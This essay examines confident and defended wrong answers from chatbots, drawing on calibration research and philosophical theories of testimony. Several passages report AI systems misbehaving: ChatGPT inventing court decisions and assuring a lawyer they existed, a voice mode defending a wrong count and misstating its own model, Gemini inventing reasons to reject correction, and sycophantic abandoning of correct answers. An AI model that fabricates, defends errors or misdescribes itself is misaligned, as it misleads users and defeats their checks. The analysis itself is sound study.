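# Confident wrong answers and the trust people place in fluent machine testimony

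## What a confident wrong answer is

A confident wrong answer is a false statement worded as if it were certain. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, produce such answers in the same fluent prose as their correct ones, and many people now ask these programs for facts they would once have looked up. The harm a wrong answer does may depend on how the program words it. A short invented exchange shows the main differences.

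Suppose a user asks a chatbot when the Sydney Harbour Bridge opened, which was in 1932. If the chatbot replies, "Perhaps 1930," it makes a *plain error*, a wrong answer given without marks of certainty or supporting argument. If it replies, "It opened in 1930," it makes a *confident error*, a wrong answer worded as if it were certain. If the user then objects that a guidebook gives 1932, and the chatbot replies, "1930 is right; 1932 is when tolls began," it makes a *defended error*, a wrong answer supported by reasons or upheld when someone questions it. An examiner who marked only the date would give all three replies the same score. The third reply is right that tolls began in 1932, but they began then because the bridge had just opened. In 1930 there was no roadway to open, since the two halves of the steel arch met only in August of that year. The reply falsely suggests that the bridge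 was already open when tolls began, which explains away the user's only evidence.

Confident errors differ from plain ones by degree. Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026), in *Wrong with Confidence*, sorted the answers of five models by how sure they sounded. The lowest level held answers with a *hedge*, wording that marks uncertainty, such as "I think" or "possibly". The highest required a word like "definitely", and only 2.1% of the wrong answers reached it. Another 73.2% were in a middle level, which included both flat statements and mild qualifiers such as "likely". So the typical confident error probably looks like "It opened in 1930", and a reader takes it as certain because nothing in it suggests otherwise. An error can also be defended with an argument, whatever its tone. "I think 1930, because the two halves of the arch met that year" is a defended error, even though it contains a hedge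 and the reason is true.

*A phenomenology and epistemology of large language models*, by Heersmink, de Rooij and colleagues, reports that in March 2023 ChatGPT confidently dated the Mona Lisa to 1815, almost three centuries after Leonardo's death. ChatGPT has also defended an error when challenged. *ChatGPT Straight Up Tries to Gaslight User After Being Confronted* (Landymore, 2026) describes a video in which its voice mode counts three e's in "seventeen". The program spelled the word correctly, with all four, but still gave three as the total each time the user objected. Google's Gemini 3 went further in November 2025, when the researcher Andrej Karpathy tried to persuade it that the year was no longer 2024. In a post quoted in The Hans India's *Gemini 3 Gets Humbled After Google Search Corrects Its Confusion*, Karpathy wrote that the model "kept inventing reasons" why he must be tricking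 it.

Unlike those two users, the lawyers in Mata v. Avianca did not know the right answer. They represented a passenger who said a metal serving cart had struck his knee on a flight (*Mata v Avianca sanctions order*, 2023), and they cited court decisions that ChatGPT had made up. Hinshaw's *New York Lawyer Who Cited Non-Existent Cases Generated by ChatGPT* describes excerpts in which one of the lawyers asked the chatbot whether one of these decisions, the Varghese case, was real and what its source was. ChatGPT replied that the case "does indeed exist" and that legal databases held it, according to the judge's opinion, as quoted by the law firm Proskauer. The lawyer's questions were sensible, but he put them to the program that had produced the error. The judge sanctioned the lawyers.

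### How the program produces an answer, and its tone

A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. During its first stage of training, the model receives sequences of text and predicts the next token. The training procedure compares the prediction with the actual next token, adjusts the model's internal weights to shrink the difference, and repeats this across an enormous collection of writing. When a user later types a question, the model predicts the next token, adds it to the text, and predicts again from the longer text.

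Given the half-finished sentence "The Sydney Harbour Bridge opened in", a model might assign a probability of 90% to "1932", 4% to "1930" and small amounts to other years. (The figures are invented, and they treat a year as one token.) If the program draws its next token in proportion to these probabilities, about four replies in a hundred will say 1930, worded as flatly as the others. In those replies, the model generates everything that follows, including any response to the user's objection, as a continuation of text that already contains "1930".

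In practice a good model would seldom miss this date, because so many texts repeat it. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, show mathematically why rarer facts are harder. Their result concerns models after the first stage of training, in a simplified setting. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, such a model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no mistakes. Wrong answers are therefore more common on obscure subjects, such as a minor footbridge, where the user is also least likely to have a guidebook to check.

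A second stage of training turns the program into an assistant. It typically includes reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards answers that people rate highly. According to *A practical risk framework for large language model use*, a guide for life scientists, this stage also makes models *sycophantic*, meaning they tend to agree with the user even when the user is wrong. A model can therefore abandon a correct date when the user disputes it, as well as defend a false one.

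The same process produces an answer's tone and its content. The program produces "perhaps" when training has made it a likely next word. It may be unlikely partly because human raters tend to mark down answers that express uncertainty, a possibility raised in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* (Steyvers and Peters, 2025). When a person says "I'm certain", listeners usually take the words as a report, honest or not, of how sure the person is. A model can generate the same sentence without any such state behind it. In the "seventeen" video, the voice mode also described itself falsely. It said it ran on GPT-6, but an OpenAI employee later explained that it ran on an older model, GPT-Live-1. There may still be a link between a model's wording and what goes on inside it, but somebody has to measure that link before relying on it.

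### Three things called confidence

Researchers use the word "confidence" for at least three different quantities, and a good deal of confusion comes from sliding between them.

- *Internal probability* is the probability the model assigns to its answer. In the example above, the model that wrote "1930" gave that year 4%. On a multiple-choice question researchers can read the figure off directly. For free-form answers they often sample several replies and check how far these agree in meaning.
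- *Stated confidence* is the number the model gives when someone asks how sure it is, such as "90%" or "9 out of 10".
- *Conveyed certainty* is how sure the wording sounds to a reader when nobody has asked for a number.

Most users see only the wording of an answer. They can ask the model to rate its confidence as a number, but many commercial systems do not reveal the model's internal probabilities. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, tested whether the two match. They gave eight sets of classification questions to 30 openly available models, asked each model to rate its confidence from 0 to 10, and compared the ratings with the internal probabilities. Averaged over whole tasks and settings, the two were moderately correlated, at 0.48 (1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation). A user deciding whether to believe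 a particular answer needs the ratings to track the probabilities from one question to the next, and there the average correlation was only 0.135.

Zhang and colleagues also put a line of criticism, approval or irrelevant text before the question. All three raised the stated confidence and made it track the internal probability less closely. Stated confidence can be even less reliable in smaller models. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models with three to nine billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network), when asked for their confidence as a percentage, mostly gave a figure near the maximum whether they were right or wrong.

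These results come largely from small and medium-sized open models, and Steyvers and Peters note that larger models tend to do better, so the figures may overstate or understate how well any given commercial chatbot performs. Internal probability is not a fully reliable standard either, since a model can assign 95% probability to a false statement.

### Calibration

*Calibration* is how closely a speaker's stated confidence matches how often the speaker is right. A speaker who says "I am 80% sure" of each of 100 answers is perfectly calibrated at that level if 80 of them are true. If only 60 are true, the speaker is overconfident by 20 percentage points, and if 95 are true, underconfident by 15.

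Good calibration does not by itself tell a listener which answers to doubt. A speaker who gives 100 answers, says "80%" each time and is right 80 times is perfectly calibrated, but the 20 errors could be anywhere among the answers. Another speaker says "98%" for 50 answers and gets 49 right, then says "62%" for the other 50 and gets 31 right. This speaker is also perfectly calibrated and right 80 times, but 19 of the 20 errors are among the answers given at 62%. Steyvers and Peters use the term *sensitivity* for how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

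Researchers commonly measure miscalibration by grouping answers by stated confidence, then averaging the gaps between confidence and accuracy across the groups, with more weight given to larger groups. By this measure, Zhang and colleagues found an average gap of about 29 points in models further trained to follow instructions, as chatbots are, and 19 points in models without that training.

"It opened in 1930" contains no percentage, so applying the idea to ordinary wording requires someone to decide what level of confidence a flat statement conveys. If readers take flat statements as 100% certain, a model that states everything flatly and is right 80 times in 100 is overconfident by 20 points, even if it never writes "certainly".

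### What the listener is offered, and the question that follows

Hardly anyone alive saw the bridge open, so people learn the date from a book, a teacher or a plaque. Philosophers call this *testimony*, which means telling someone that something is so and offering that statement as a reason to believe it. They disagree over whether a machine can testify. Heersmink and colleagues, for example, class chatbots as "surrogate experts", tools that cannot testify but can point people to what real experts have said.

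A speaker who lacks the answer can also *abstain*, which means declining to answer or asking for missing information instead of guessing. If the user writes only "When did the bridge open?", the best reply is "Which bridge?" Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for and received three different wrong expansions. A reliable human assistant would have said "I don't know" or asked for context. Even researchers can mistake abstentions for wrong answers. The two raters working for Sadi and colleagues agreed closely with each other, but both had marked many requests for clarification as wrong, and a later check reclassified 247 replies as abstentions.

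The corresponding fault in the listener is *overreliance*, which means accepting a system's wrong answers when one should have rejected or checked them. A lawyer who files an unchecked citation has failed in this way, but someone who repeats "1930" in idle conversation perhaps has not. Steyvers and Peters suggest that people without expertise in a subject may be especially swayed by surface features of an answer, such as its length or the absence of hedges.

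On one view, a defended error is worse than a plain one because the defence does a separate harm. The remark about tolls gives the user a reason to distrust the guidebook, so the user keeps believing the mistake even after checking the guidebook, which would otherwise have corrected it. On this view, developers should care about how a model argues when it is wrong, as well as how often it is wrong.

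Others hold that accuracy is what counts. If a model is right 98 times in 100, its persuasiveness mostly leads people to believe true things, and any change that makes its answers easier to dismiss puts 98 correct beliefs at risk to weaken two false ones. They would rather work on eliminating the two wrong answers.

A more relaxed view is that listeners can protect themselves from overconfidence. People dealt with overconfident salesmen and experts long before chatbots, and they tend to trust a speaker less after catching a mistake. Whether they can do the same with a machine depends a good deal on how often they learn that it was wrong, and the user who accepts the story about tolls does not know that it is false.

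## Whether a machine's answer counts as testimony

Suppose the user who wanted the date of the Sydney Harbour Bridge had asked a tour guide, and the guide had replied, "It opened in 1932." Most people would believe the guide and think they were justified in doing so. If a chatbot gives the same answer, it is harder to say what justifies believing it. Philosophers have debated human testimony for centuries but have argued about chatbots for only a few years. They disagree about how much weight to give a confident tone and who is at fault when a confident answer is false.

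### What entitles a listener to believe a speaker

Speakers make mistakes and tell lies, so it is not obvious when someone's word alone is enough to justify a belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* (2006) describes two main camps, which disagree over whether the justification has to come from the listener's other sources of knowledge, such as perception, memory and inference.

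*Reductionists* say the visitor may believe the guide only with independent evidence that the guide, or guides in general, can be relied on. Philosophers usually trace this view to David Hume. He thought no kind of reasoning "more common, more useful, and even necessary to human life" than reasoning from testimony, in a passage that Gelfert quotes in *Testimony* (2018). But Hume held that testimony gets its force from people's experience that reports usually match the facts. Elizabeth Fricker, a present-day reductionist, has a more manageable requirement, which is that the listener assess this speaker, on this occasion, for signs of dishonesty or incompetence.

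C. A. J. Coady objected to Hume that nobody has checked enough reports at first hand to conclude that testimony is generally reliable. Most of what people call checking is comparing one report with another. Coady is a *non-reductionist*. Non-reductionists hold that a listener has a default right to believe what a speaker says unless there is a reason for doubt, which philosophers call a *defeater*. For example, if a tour guide is drunk, or a guidebook contradicts the year the guide gave, the listener loses that right.

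Non-reductionists still have to explain where the right to trust testimony comes from. Thomas Reid, Hume's contemporary, thought that nature had given people two matching dispositions, one to tell the truth and one to believe what others tell them. Tyler Burge argues more abstractly that an intelligible statement that someone presents as true is a sign of a rational source, and that a rational source is, other things being equal, a source of truth.

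On Richard Moran's *assurance view*, a listener's right to believe a speaker comes from the speaker taking responsibility for the truth of what they say. A footprint is evidence that someone passed, regardless of anyone's intentions. A guide who tells a visitor the date also takes responsibility for its being true, so a visitor who accepts that assurance may complain if the date is wrong. A common objection is that a passer-by who overhears the guide seems to learn the date just as well, although the guide assured the passer-by of nothing.

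### Instruments and a third kind of source

According to Freiman (2024), in *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony*, the common view that only persons can testify rests on three assumptions. A testifier must intend to tell someone something, be open to assessment as a rational and responsible agent, and be someone a listener can trust in the full sense. Letting down a listener who trusts in this sense can amount to betrayal, rather than the mere disappointment a broken lift causes.

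The common view allows that people can learn from machines. Elizabeth Fricker calls recorded station announcements "fake testimony", yet she accepts that a passenger who discovers the voice is automated can go on believing the train times. The passenger learns from the announcement roughly as one learns the temperature from a thermometer. Iizuka (2024), in *Taking It Not at Face Value*, describes the philosopher Ernest Sosa's conditions for such learning. The instrument must be reliable in the situation, and the user must have some non-arbitrary ground for assuming so, such as a run of good results or another person's recommendation. These conditions are close to those that reductionists set for believing a human speaker.

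Iizuka points out a practical advantage of the instrument view, which is that people can learn from an instrument without taking its reading at face value. Someone who keeps a clock ten minutes fast sees 1:55 and believes it is 1:45. Similarly, a translator who has noticed that ChatGPT tends to render the philosophical term "defeat" with the Japanese word for losing a contest can substitute the right word each time. The user needs the instrument to be stable. A clock that is sometimes five minutes slow and sometimes four hours fast is useless, even if it is often right. Many confident errors are irregular in this way. The chatbot in the earlier example gave 1930 in about four replies out of a hundred, and nothing distinguished those replies from the rest.

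Freiman objects that the comparison with thermometers treats a chatbot's output as a sign to interpret, whereas a chatbot produces statements in ordinary language. *The Inconsistency Critique* (2026) adds that in practice people treat AI systems as informants about facts and reasoning, rather than as mere sources of information like thermometers.

Freiman therefore proposes a third category, "AI-testimony". It covers output that states or implies a proposition, that the user perceives much as they would a person's statement, and that an AI generated with no other human directly involved. This excludes a text message that a phone reads aloud, which is the sender's own testimony, and a recorded announcement, which a person composed. In Freiman's scheme, responsibility and trust belong to the people and institutions behind the machine.

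The category of AI-testimony fits chatbots well, but it is little help in deciding whether to believe them. Freiman's definition of gaining knowledge by AI-testimony adds only that the proposition must be true. As written, it would credit a user with knowledge when a chatbot happened to give the right year on a subject it usually got wrong, and most theorists of knowledge would reject that. In *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, Bell (2026) argues more broadly that inventing or revising concepts for AI does little to settle the important questions. Bell proposes that philosophers reason about a chatbot as if it were a human testifier, without claiming that it is one, as scientists reason with models.

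### Whether a chatbot can assert anything

Telling someone something seems to require the ability to assert it. One of the two requirements for assertion that Butlin and Viebahn (2025) set in *AI assertion* is that the speaker's outputs have a *descriptive function*, meaning roughly that their function is to be true or informative. A language model that has completed only its first stage of training does not meet this requirement, since its outputs function only to be likely continuations of text, but a model trained further for correctness may meet it.

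The other requirement is that the people a speaker deals with can sanction it. As Williams and Bayne (2024) explain in *Chatting with Bots*, Butlin and Viebahn mean that listeners must keep track of the speaker's credibility, the speaker must be sensitive to this, and losing credibility must be bad for the speaker. Users can keep track of how often a chatbot is right, and training on human ratings arguably makes a model sensitive to such judgements. But Butlin and Viebahn see little reason to think that anything is bad for a current chatbot. They imagine a thermometer that has a button for reporting wrong readings and that cleans and recalibrates itself after enough reports. It responds to criticism, but it would be odd to say that the reports had punished it. They suggest that a system would probably need to be conscious or to care about something in order to have interests.

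Williams and Bayne take these objections seriously but doubt that assertion is all or nothing. It is unclear whether a toddler who answers "zoo!" when someone asks about the day has asserted anything. The child has partial forms of some of the abilities that assertion needs, which they call *proto-assertion*. They think chatbots also fall between asserting and not asserting, though with a different mix of abilities. Chatbots switch between stating, asking, warning and telling stories, and they explain and defend what they have stated.

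Williams and Bayne rest part of their case on experiments by Marks and Tegmark on two models from the LLaMA family. Marks and Tegmark found patterns of internal activity that tracked whether a statement was true. When they shifted the activity along those patterns, the models treated false statements as true and true ones as false. This suggests that something belief-like can influence a chatbot's answers, though it doesn't show that chatbots have beliefs. The self-correcting thermometer has nothing belief-like and cannot defend a reading, so Williams and Bayne can exclude it without excluding chatbots.

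However, the ability to defend a statement is an awkward test of whether a machine can make assertions. Williams and Bayne note that people expect an asserter to defend a claim against reasonable challenges and to retract it if it proves unsupported. The voice mode that counted three e's in "seventeen" stood by its wrong answer. A sycophantic model that abandons a correct date when challenged has the opposite fault. A chatbot can therefore argue like a real asserter without being good at judging when to defend a claim and when to retract it.

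### Make-believe and missing minds

Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, argues that most major theories of meaning imply that a chatbot's output is literally meaningless, because the program has no intention to communicate and does not follow linguistic conventions as speakers do. Yet people learn things from chatbots. To explain this, Mallory proposes that the output is *fictionally* meaningful. It serves as a prop in a game of make-believe, as a banana can serve as a dagger in a play, and the chatbot is a character in the game.

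Mallory's main example is ELIZA, a simple program that Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s to imitate a psychotherapist. Weizenbaum's secretary knew it was only a program, but after a few exchanges she asked him to leave the room. Weizenbaum took this as a sign of delusion. Mallory thinks she was no more deluded than a theatregoer who cries when a character dies.

Make-believe can also teach people about the real world. Someone who imagines Italy as a boot can learn where a town lies, and someone who treats a pocket calculator as answering questions can learn a sum. The calculator can teach this because its outputs correspond systematically to the right answers. Mallory says trust in chatbots should depend on details such as their design, their training data and how far outsiders can examine them. He leaves the full account to others.

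Williams and Bayne object that Mallory's account makes a chatbot only a more convincing prop than a calculator, when it seems closer to a speaker in substance as well as appearance. The account also fits some users less well than others, such as the lawyer in the Mata case, who asked whether a court decision was real and wanted an answer he could take to a judge. Mallory accepts that some users hold false beliefs about what they are dealing with.

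*LLM-generated text is not testimony* (2025), an essay by TsviBT on the discussion site LessWrong, takes a harsher view. It mainly criticizes people who publish a model's text as though someone had written it. TsviBT argues that readers want contact with the thinking behind the words, whereas a model's sentence is "said by no one, to no one, for no reason". A person who asserts something stakes some reputation on it, can answer follow-up questions, and may later change position for reasons that readers can trace.

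Commenters disputed parts of this. One pointed out that a recent model, given a hard enough task, writes code, corrects itself and looks up information. Another asked readers to imagine two posts that turn out to be a model's work. The first is a 2,000-digit number that refutes the Collatz conjecture, a famous claim about whole numbers. Anyone can easily verify the number, so it keeps its value. The second is a collection of veterans' first-person accounts of human rights abuses in Vietnam, which loses all its value.

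That comparison suggests that the missing speaker matters most when readers cannot check a claim and must rely on someone who was there. Many factual answers fall in between. The bridge's opening date is on record, so an answer can be useful by sending the reader to the record. A fabricated court decision looks just as useful until someone searches for it and finds that it doesn't exist.

### Indifference to truth

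In *ChatGPT is bullshit*, Hicks, Humphries and Slater (2024) use "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of statements made without concern for whether they are true, as opposed to lies, which the speaker believes to be false. They argue that a program like ChatGPT cannot be concerned with truth, and that its designers built it to produce text that looks like statements of fact. They therefore reject "lying" and "hallucinating" as names for its false claims.

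Humphries, in *Distinction Between Soft Bullshit and Hard Bullshit*, describes soft bullshit as any utterance produced without regard for the truth. Hard bullshit also involves an attempt to deceive people about what the speaker is doing. On this analysis, a chatbot's true answers are soft bullshit too, so a confident error is ordinary output that happens to be false.

*Is ChatGPT Really Bullshit?*, a short reply, objects that Frankfurt's concept is moral and does not apply to non-agents. The objection is strong against hard bullshit, which requires an intention to deceive, but weaker against soft bullshit, which requires only a lack of concern for the truth. A program can lack that concern without being an agent.

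The concept of soft bullshit is too broad. A thermometer has no regard for the truth either, but people rely on it because someone built it to follow the temperature. Users need to know how well a model's training has made its answers follow the facts, which they can't infer from its lack of concern for the truth. In *ChatGPT is not bullshit*, Routledge asks for memorable concepts that identify particular kinds of problematic output, instead of a blanket moral judgement. "Defended error" could be one of them.

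### Why the usual checks fail

Whether or not a chatbot's answer counts as testimony, the reader still has to decide whether to believe it. Magnus, in *On trusting chatbots*, compares this to reading a claim on an unfamiliar website and examines five methods people use to judge such claims. He thinks a published accuracy figure would not settle whether to believe an answer, because accuracy varies with the chatbot, the latest update, the topic and the phrasing of the question.

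One test is whether the source is an *authority*. Magnus argues that a chatbot cannot be one, because it models what people write and has no independent model of the world. If it were trained on chess games and everything people have written about chess, it might play decently for a while, then make an illegal move or tell a story about Bobby Fischer. He considers a counterexample in which a model trained only on records of Othello games developed an internal representation of the board. Magnus replies that in a general chatbot, any such representation would be part of a model of all discourse, and unrelated text could disrupt it.

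This step in his argument has aged worst. His examples used ChatGPT 3.5, which could not consult the legal databases it told the lawyer it had checked. Chatbots can now find sources and work from them. Many human experts also know most of their subject from reading. His warning still applies when a model answers from its training alone or misreports what it has retrieved.

Readers also judge by style. Someone who writes like a physicist probably knows some physics, because people usually pick up the facts of a field while learning to talk like its members. A model trained on experts' prose can learn the style without the facts. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) uses the word "Epistemia" for the wider condition in which plausible language replaces evaluation. Magnus's argument about style does not depend on chatbots being inaccurate, because a model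 that is right 98 times in 100 can write its two wrong answers in the same expert style as its correct ones.

The test of *plausible content* is useful mainly for rejecting answers. When Magnus asked ChatGPT about the James-Rudner-Douglas thesis, it named the proponents as William James, Karl Popper and C. I. Lewis. The thesis's name alone shows that two of these are wrong. But a plausible answer, such as "It opened in 1930", may still be a guess. A person would usually signal that they were guessing, whereas Magnus says a chatbot's expressions of timidity or confidence are set independently of its claims.

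A more careful reader might test a source by asking about things the reader already knows. Magnus calls this "calibration", but "spot-checking" is a safer name because the test has nothing to do with matching confidence to accuracy. It works with people because it would be a coincidence if their knowledge ran out exactly where the reader's did. It failed with ChatGPT. When Magnus opened a conversation by asking about the James-Rudner-Douglas thesis, the chatbot replied that it had no information. When he first asked about inductive risk, a related and much-discussed topic, it answered well and then produced several paragraphs about the thesis, often terrible ones. The good answer gave the reader a reason to trust the chatbot, but it also helped to cause the bad answer.

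The last method is *sampling*, or consulting several sources. Magnus thinks that asking several chatbots, or one chatbot several times, is little better than asking once, and that a reader who also consults traditional sources hardly needs the chatbot. He seems too pessimistic. When Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for, they got three different answers, so they could tell that at least two were wrong. Agreement would have proved less, because different models learn from much of the same text.

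Magnus concludes that people should not trust a chatbot without a reason they can explain clearly, which is in effect a reductionist's demand. He does not claim to have shown that nobody should ever trust one.

### What a sure tone is worth

For a reductionist, how much trust a sure tone deserves depends on its record. If a guide's statements have been true more often with "definitely" than with "I think", then "definitely" is evidence, and the same would hold for a chatbot. On the instrument view, "definitely" is another reading, which is informative only if people have tested it. Zhang and colleagues found that stated confidence barely followed internal probability from one question to the next, which is a reason for caution, though their finding concerns confidence given in numbers, not wording.

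The default right to believe a speaker, by contrast, covers whatever the speaker presents as true. A flat statement already does that, so "It *definitely* opened in 1930" gives the listener no further right. "Perhaps 1930" does not present 1930 as true, so the default right hardly applies to it. If non-reductionists extended the right to chatbots without restriction, it would therefore entitle users to believe a confident error but not a hedged one.

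Tone matters most on the assurance view. A guide who says "I'd stake my job on it" takes on more responsibility than one who says "I believe so", and gives the visitor more to rely on. Butlin and Viebahn's requirement about sanctions explains why the same words from a chatbot give no such assurance, since it has no job to lose. For Mallory, the chatbot's certainty belongs to a fictional character. Sherlock Holmes's confidence is part of his character, and readers would need to know how Conan Doyle did his research before relying on it for facts about London. Williams and Bayne can give tone a little more weight if belief-like states inside the model turn out to influence how sure it sounds.

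### Who answers for the falsehood

Freiman quotes the philosopher Sanford Goldberg, who writes that when a computer gives false information, people blame the programmer or their own use of the program, "but not the computer itself". With a language model, many people could be to blame, because one group collected the text, another rated the answers, a company released the product and a user chose the question. Freiman describes this as the problem of "many hands", in which no single person both caused the mishap and made the decision behind it, and he leaves open how to divide the responsibility.

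Some philosophers treat the chatbot as a proxy. Williams and Bayne discuss an example from Philip Nickel in which a father sends his eight-year-old daughter to buy flour. She does the talking, and he is responsible for what she says. The comparison works best where an organisation has endorsed the output in advance, as when a police department lets an AI system issue traffic fines. Williams and Bayne object that in an ordinary chat, nobody is clearly in the father's position. Nobody at the company chose the sentence about 1930 or saw it before the user did. Nickel himself allows that there may be nobody responsible for a machine's speech.

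A person can, however, take on responsibility afterwards. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026) argues that a language model inherits the products of people's testimony without the standing of a testifier, and that review and correction may begin when a person or institution takes up the output. This fits the Mata case, in which ChatGPT produced the false citations but the lawyers presented them to a court, and the judge could sanction the lawyers. If a user at home believes a chatbot's confident error, they have no such person to complain to unless the company has agreed to take responsibility for the chatbot's answers.

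### Whether a default right survives

Non-reductionists hold that we have a default right to believe a stranger, even though everyone knows that people can lie convincingly. They could say the same about chatbots, so the mere fact that chatbots make confident errors is not enough to defeat the right. It is harder to establish whether chatbots have whatever gives rise to the right. Reid's appeal to a natural disposition to tell the truth does not fit a machine. Burge's argument needs a rational source, and the dispute over assertion is about whether a chatbot is one. The nearest substitute is Butlin and Viebahn's descriptive function. If training has given a model's answers the function of being true, and has done so well, a default right to believe them is at least defensible.

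Much then depends on how well listeners can pick out the exceptions. Iizuka reports that the philosopher Adam Carter is optimistic about this, because users can filter what a chatbot tells them. Psychologists call such mental checks epistemic vigilance. Iizuka works out how much a filter could achieve in a simple model. Let *a* be the share of the chatbot's answers that are true, and *b* the chance that the listener sorts an answer correctly, believing it if it is true and ignoring it if it is false. By Bayes' theorem, the share of the listener's resulting beliefs that are true is

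*ab* / (*ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)).

A listener who is good at telling true answers from false ones can form mostly true beliefs even from an unreliable source. If only 60% of the answers are true, but the listener accepts 90% of the true ones and rejects 90% of the false ones, about 93% of the answers the listener believes are true.

Iizuka's formula uses one figure for how well the listener recognizes both truths and falsehoods, and confident errors are a reason to use two. Suppose the listener still believes 90% of the true answers. If the false ones sound better than expected and the listener believes half of them, the share of true beliefs drops from 93% to 73%. If the false answers sound exactly like the true ones, the listener believes 90% of those as well, and the share drops to 60%, the same as with no filter. Iizuka notes that it is unknown whether AI gives off the same signs of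 falsehood as humans do, and that users who unconsciously treat a program as a person may apply the wrong filter.

So when errors sound like truths, the listener's beliefs can be no more accurate than the chatbot's answers, unless something other than tone reveals the errors. That may be good enough if the chatbot is right 98 times in 100 on a subject. But the user then has to know that rate, at least roughly, and relying on it is what reductionists recommend. The default right looks safest for well-documented facts. It is weak for obscure birthdays or footbridges, and for court citations from a model that cannot look them up, because anyone who knows how these systems work knows that errors are more common there.

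The user's right to take the chatbot's word also lapses when the user opens the guidebook and finds 1932. If the chatbot then insists on 1930, taking its word again cannot restore that right, because its word is now in doubt. An argument might restore it, but only if the user can check the argument without relying on the chatbot. The story about the tolls is persuasive because half of it would pass such a check.

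## The case that defending an error is worse than making it

When a chatbot says that the Sydney Harbour Bridge opened in 1930, it misleads the user about one date. If the user then cites a guidebook with the correct date and the chatbot explains it away, the user seems worse off, even though the chatbot's date is no more wrong than before. The argument that defending an error does separate harm has five steps, and the evidence is much better for some than for others.

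### How a defence makes an error last

The argument starts from the claim that people accept an error more readily when it comes with reasons. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested something close to this on 420 students. Each student answered 30 questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, and then received an AI assistant's advice on five of them. On the last of the five, which was the question the student had answered correctly with the most confidence, the assistant always backed the wrong answer. Some students saw only a message stating that this answer was correct, while others could discuss the question with the assistant for up to five minutes. Of the students who saw only the message, 17% accepted the wrong answer, compared with 42% of those who could discuss it.

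An ordinary chatbot defending an ordinary mistake might be less persuasive, because the researchers had told this model to persuade as effectively as possible and had allowed it to make things up. The model also used more than reasons to persuade people, and flattery was the tactic most closely associated with success.

Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, came closer to isolating the effect of giving reasons. They asked 320 people to judge from a short table of facts whether a student would pass a class, or whether someone earned more than a certain income. Everyone saw a model's prediction, and most also saw a written explanation of it. People followed predictions more often when they saw an explanation. An exploratory analysis suggested that reliance on wrong predictions rose at least as much as reliance on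 right ones. Neutrally worded explanations had the clearest effect and the most forceful ones had less, so a defence can be effective without being forceful.

Second, a defence makes people less likely to check an answer, because an answer given with reasons looks as if someone has already checked it. *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* (Hila, 2024) argues that even reliable answers weaken people's incentive to understand for themselves what supports those answers. The paper doesn't measure this effect, though there is some evidence that people check confident advisers less. A defence can also undermine a check that someone does make, as the story about the tolls does when the user opens the guidebook.

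Third, a defence can add false beliefs. A user who accepts the story about the tolls now believes that traffic was crossing the bridge before 1932 and that the guidebook confuses openings with tolls. The second belief may do more damage than the wrong date, because it gives the user a reason to doubt the guidebook about other bridges. Not every defence adds false beliefs, since some use only true statements that fail to support the conclusion.

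A defence also makes the listener more confident. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, gave 27 people visual puzzles and revealed the AI's help in stages. Seeing the AI's answer raised their accuracy from 37.0% to 49.8%. Also seeing an explanation left accuracy about the same, at 48.8%, but raised average confidence from 3.61 to 3.81 on a five-point scale. Jones and colleagues found a much larger increase in confidence when they chose questions people were unsure about. After a conversation in which the assistant argued against their first answer, people's average confidence rose from 21% to 76%, while their accuracy went from 51% to 47%.

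People who are more confident in an answer are less likely to change it. In the puzzle study, when the AI's answer conflicted with a person's own, each extra point of confidence beforehand was associated with 42% lower odds of switching to the AI's answer. If confidence gained from a chatbot's defence of its answer has the same effect, the user will also resist correction from the guidebook. That is plausible, but the study measured resistance to the AI, not to later correction.

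Finally, defending errors can weaken the user's own means of correcting them. People test a doubtful claim by asking "How do you know?", which works because someone who is guessing often has no good reply. If a speaker always has a good reply, the question stops separating knowledge from guesswork. Asking can even make matters worse, as it did for some management consultants who questioned GPT-4's work and received a stronger case for it. Challenges do sometimes succeed. *The Polite Liar* (DeVilling, 2025) describes a chatbot that stated the exact time in Tokyo, then admitted it had no real-time data when the user objected, but that user already knew what was wrong with the answer.

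### What the harm could add up to

To see how the first two steps combine, suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 answers and 100 of them are wrong. In one version it only makes the errors, and in the other it also defends them.

| Illustrative figures | Plain errors | Defended errors |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 100 | 100 |
| Users accept | 60 (60%) | 80 (80%) |
| Users later catch | 24 (40% of 60) | 12 (15% of 80) |
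| False beliefs left | 36 | 68 |

If a chatbot makes *E* errors, and users accept a share *a* of them and later catch a share *c* of those they accepted, *E* × *a* × (1 − *c*) false beliefs remain. Greater acceptance alone would raise the total from 36 to 48, and weaker checking alone would raise it to 51. Together they would nearly double it, even though the chatbot makes no more errors than before.

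To bring the total back to 36 while still defending its mistakes, the chatbot could make only about 53 errors (36 ÷ 0.68). It would have to eliminate almost half of its mistakes, raising its accuracy from 90% to about 94.7%.

The table leaves out the false reasons that users may come to believe when the chatbot defends an error. If users believed one such reason for half of the 68 surviving errors, they would hold 34 more false beliefs, or 102 in all. The table also leaves out the 900 right answers, which users might accept more often if the chatbot argued for those too.

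### The novice and the experts

Users have some reason to trust a well-argued answer. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asks how a novice can reasonably choose between two experts who disagree, and gives skill in argument a small but legitimate role. He traces the problem to Plato, whose Socrates asks whether a man can tell a real doctor from someone pretending to be one.

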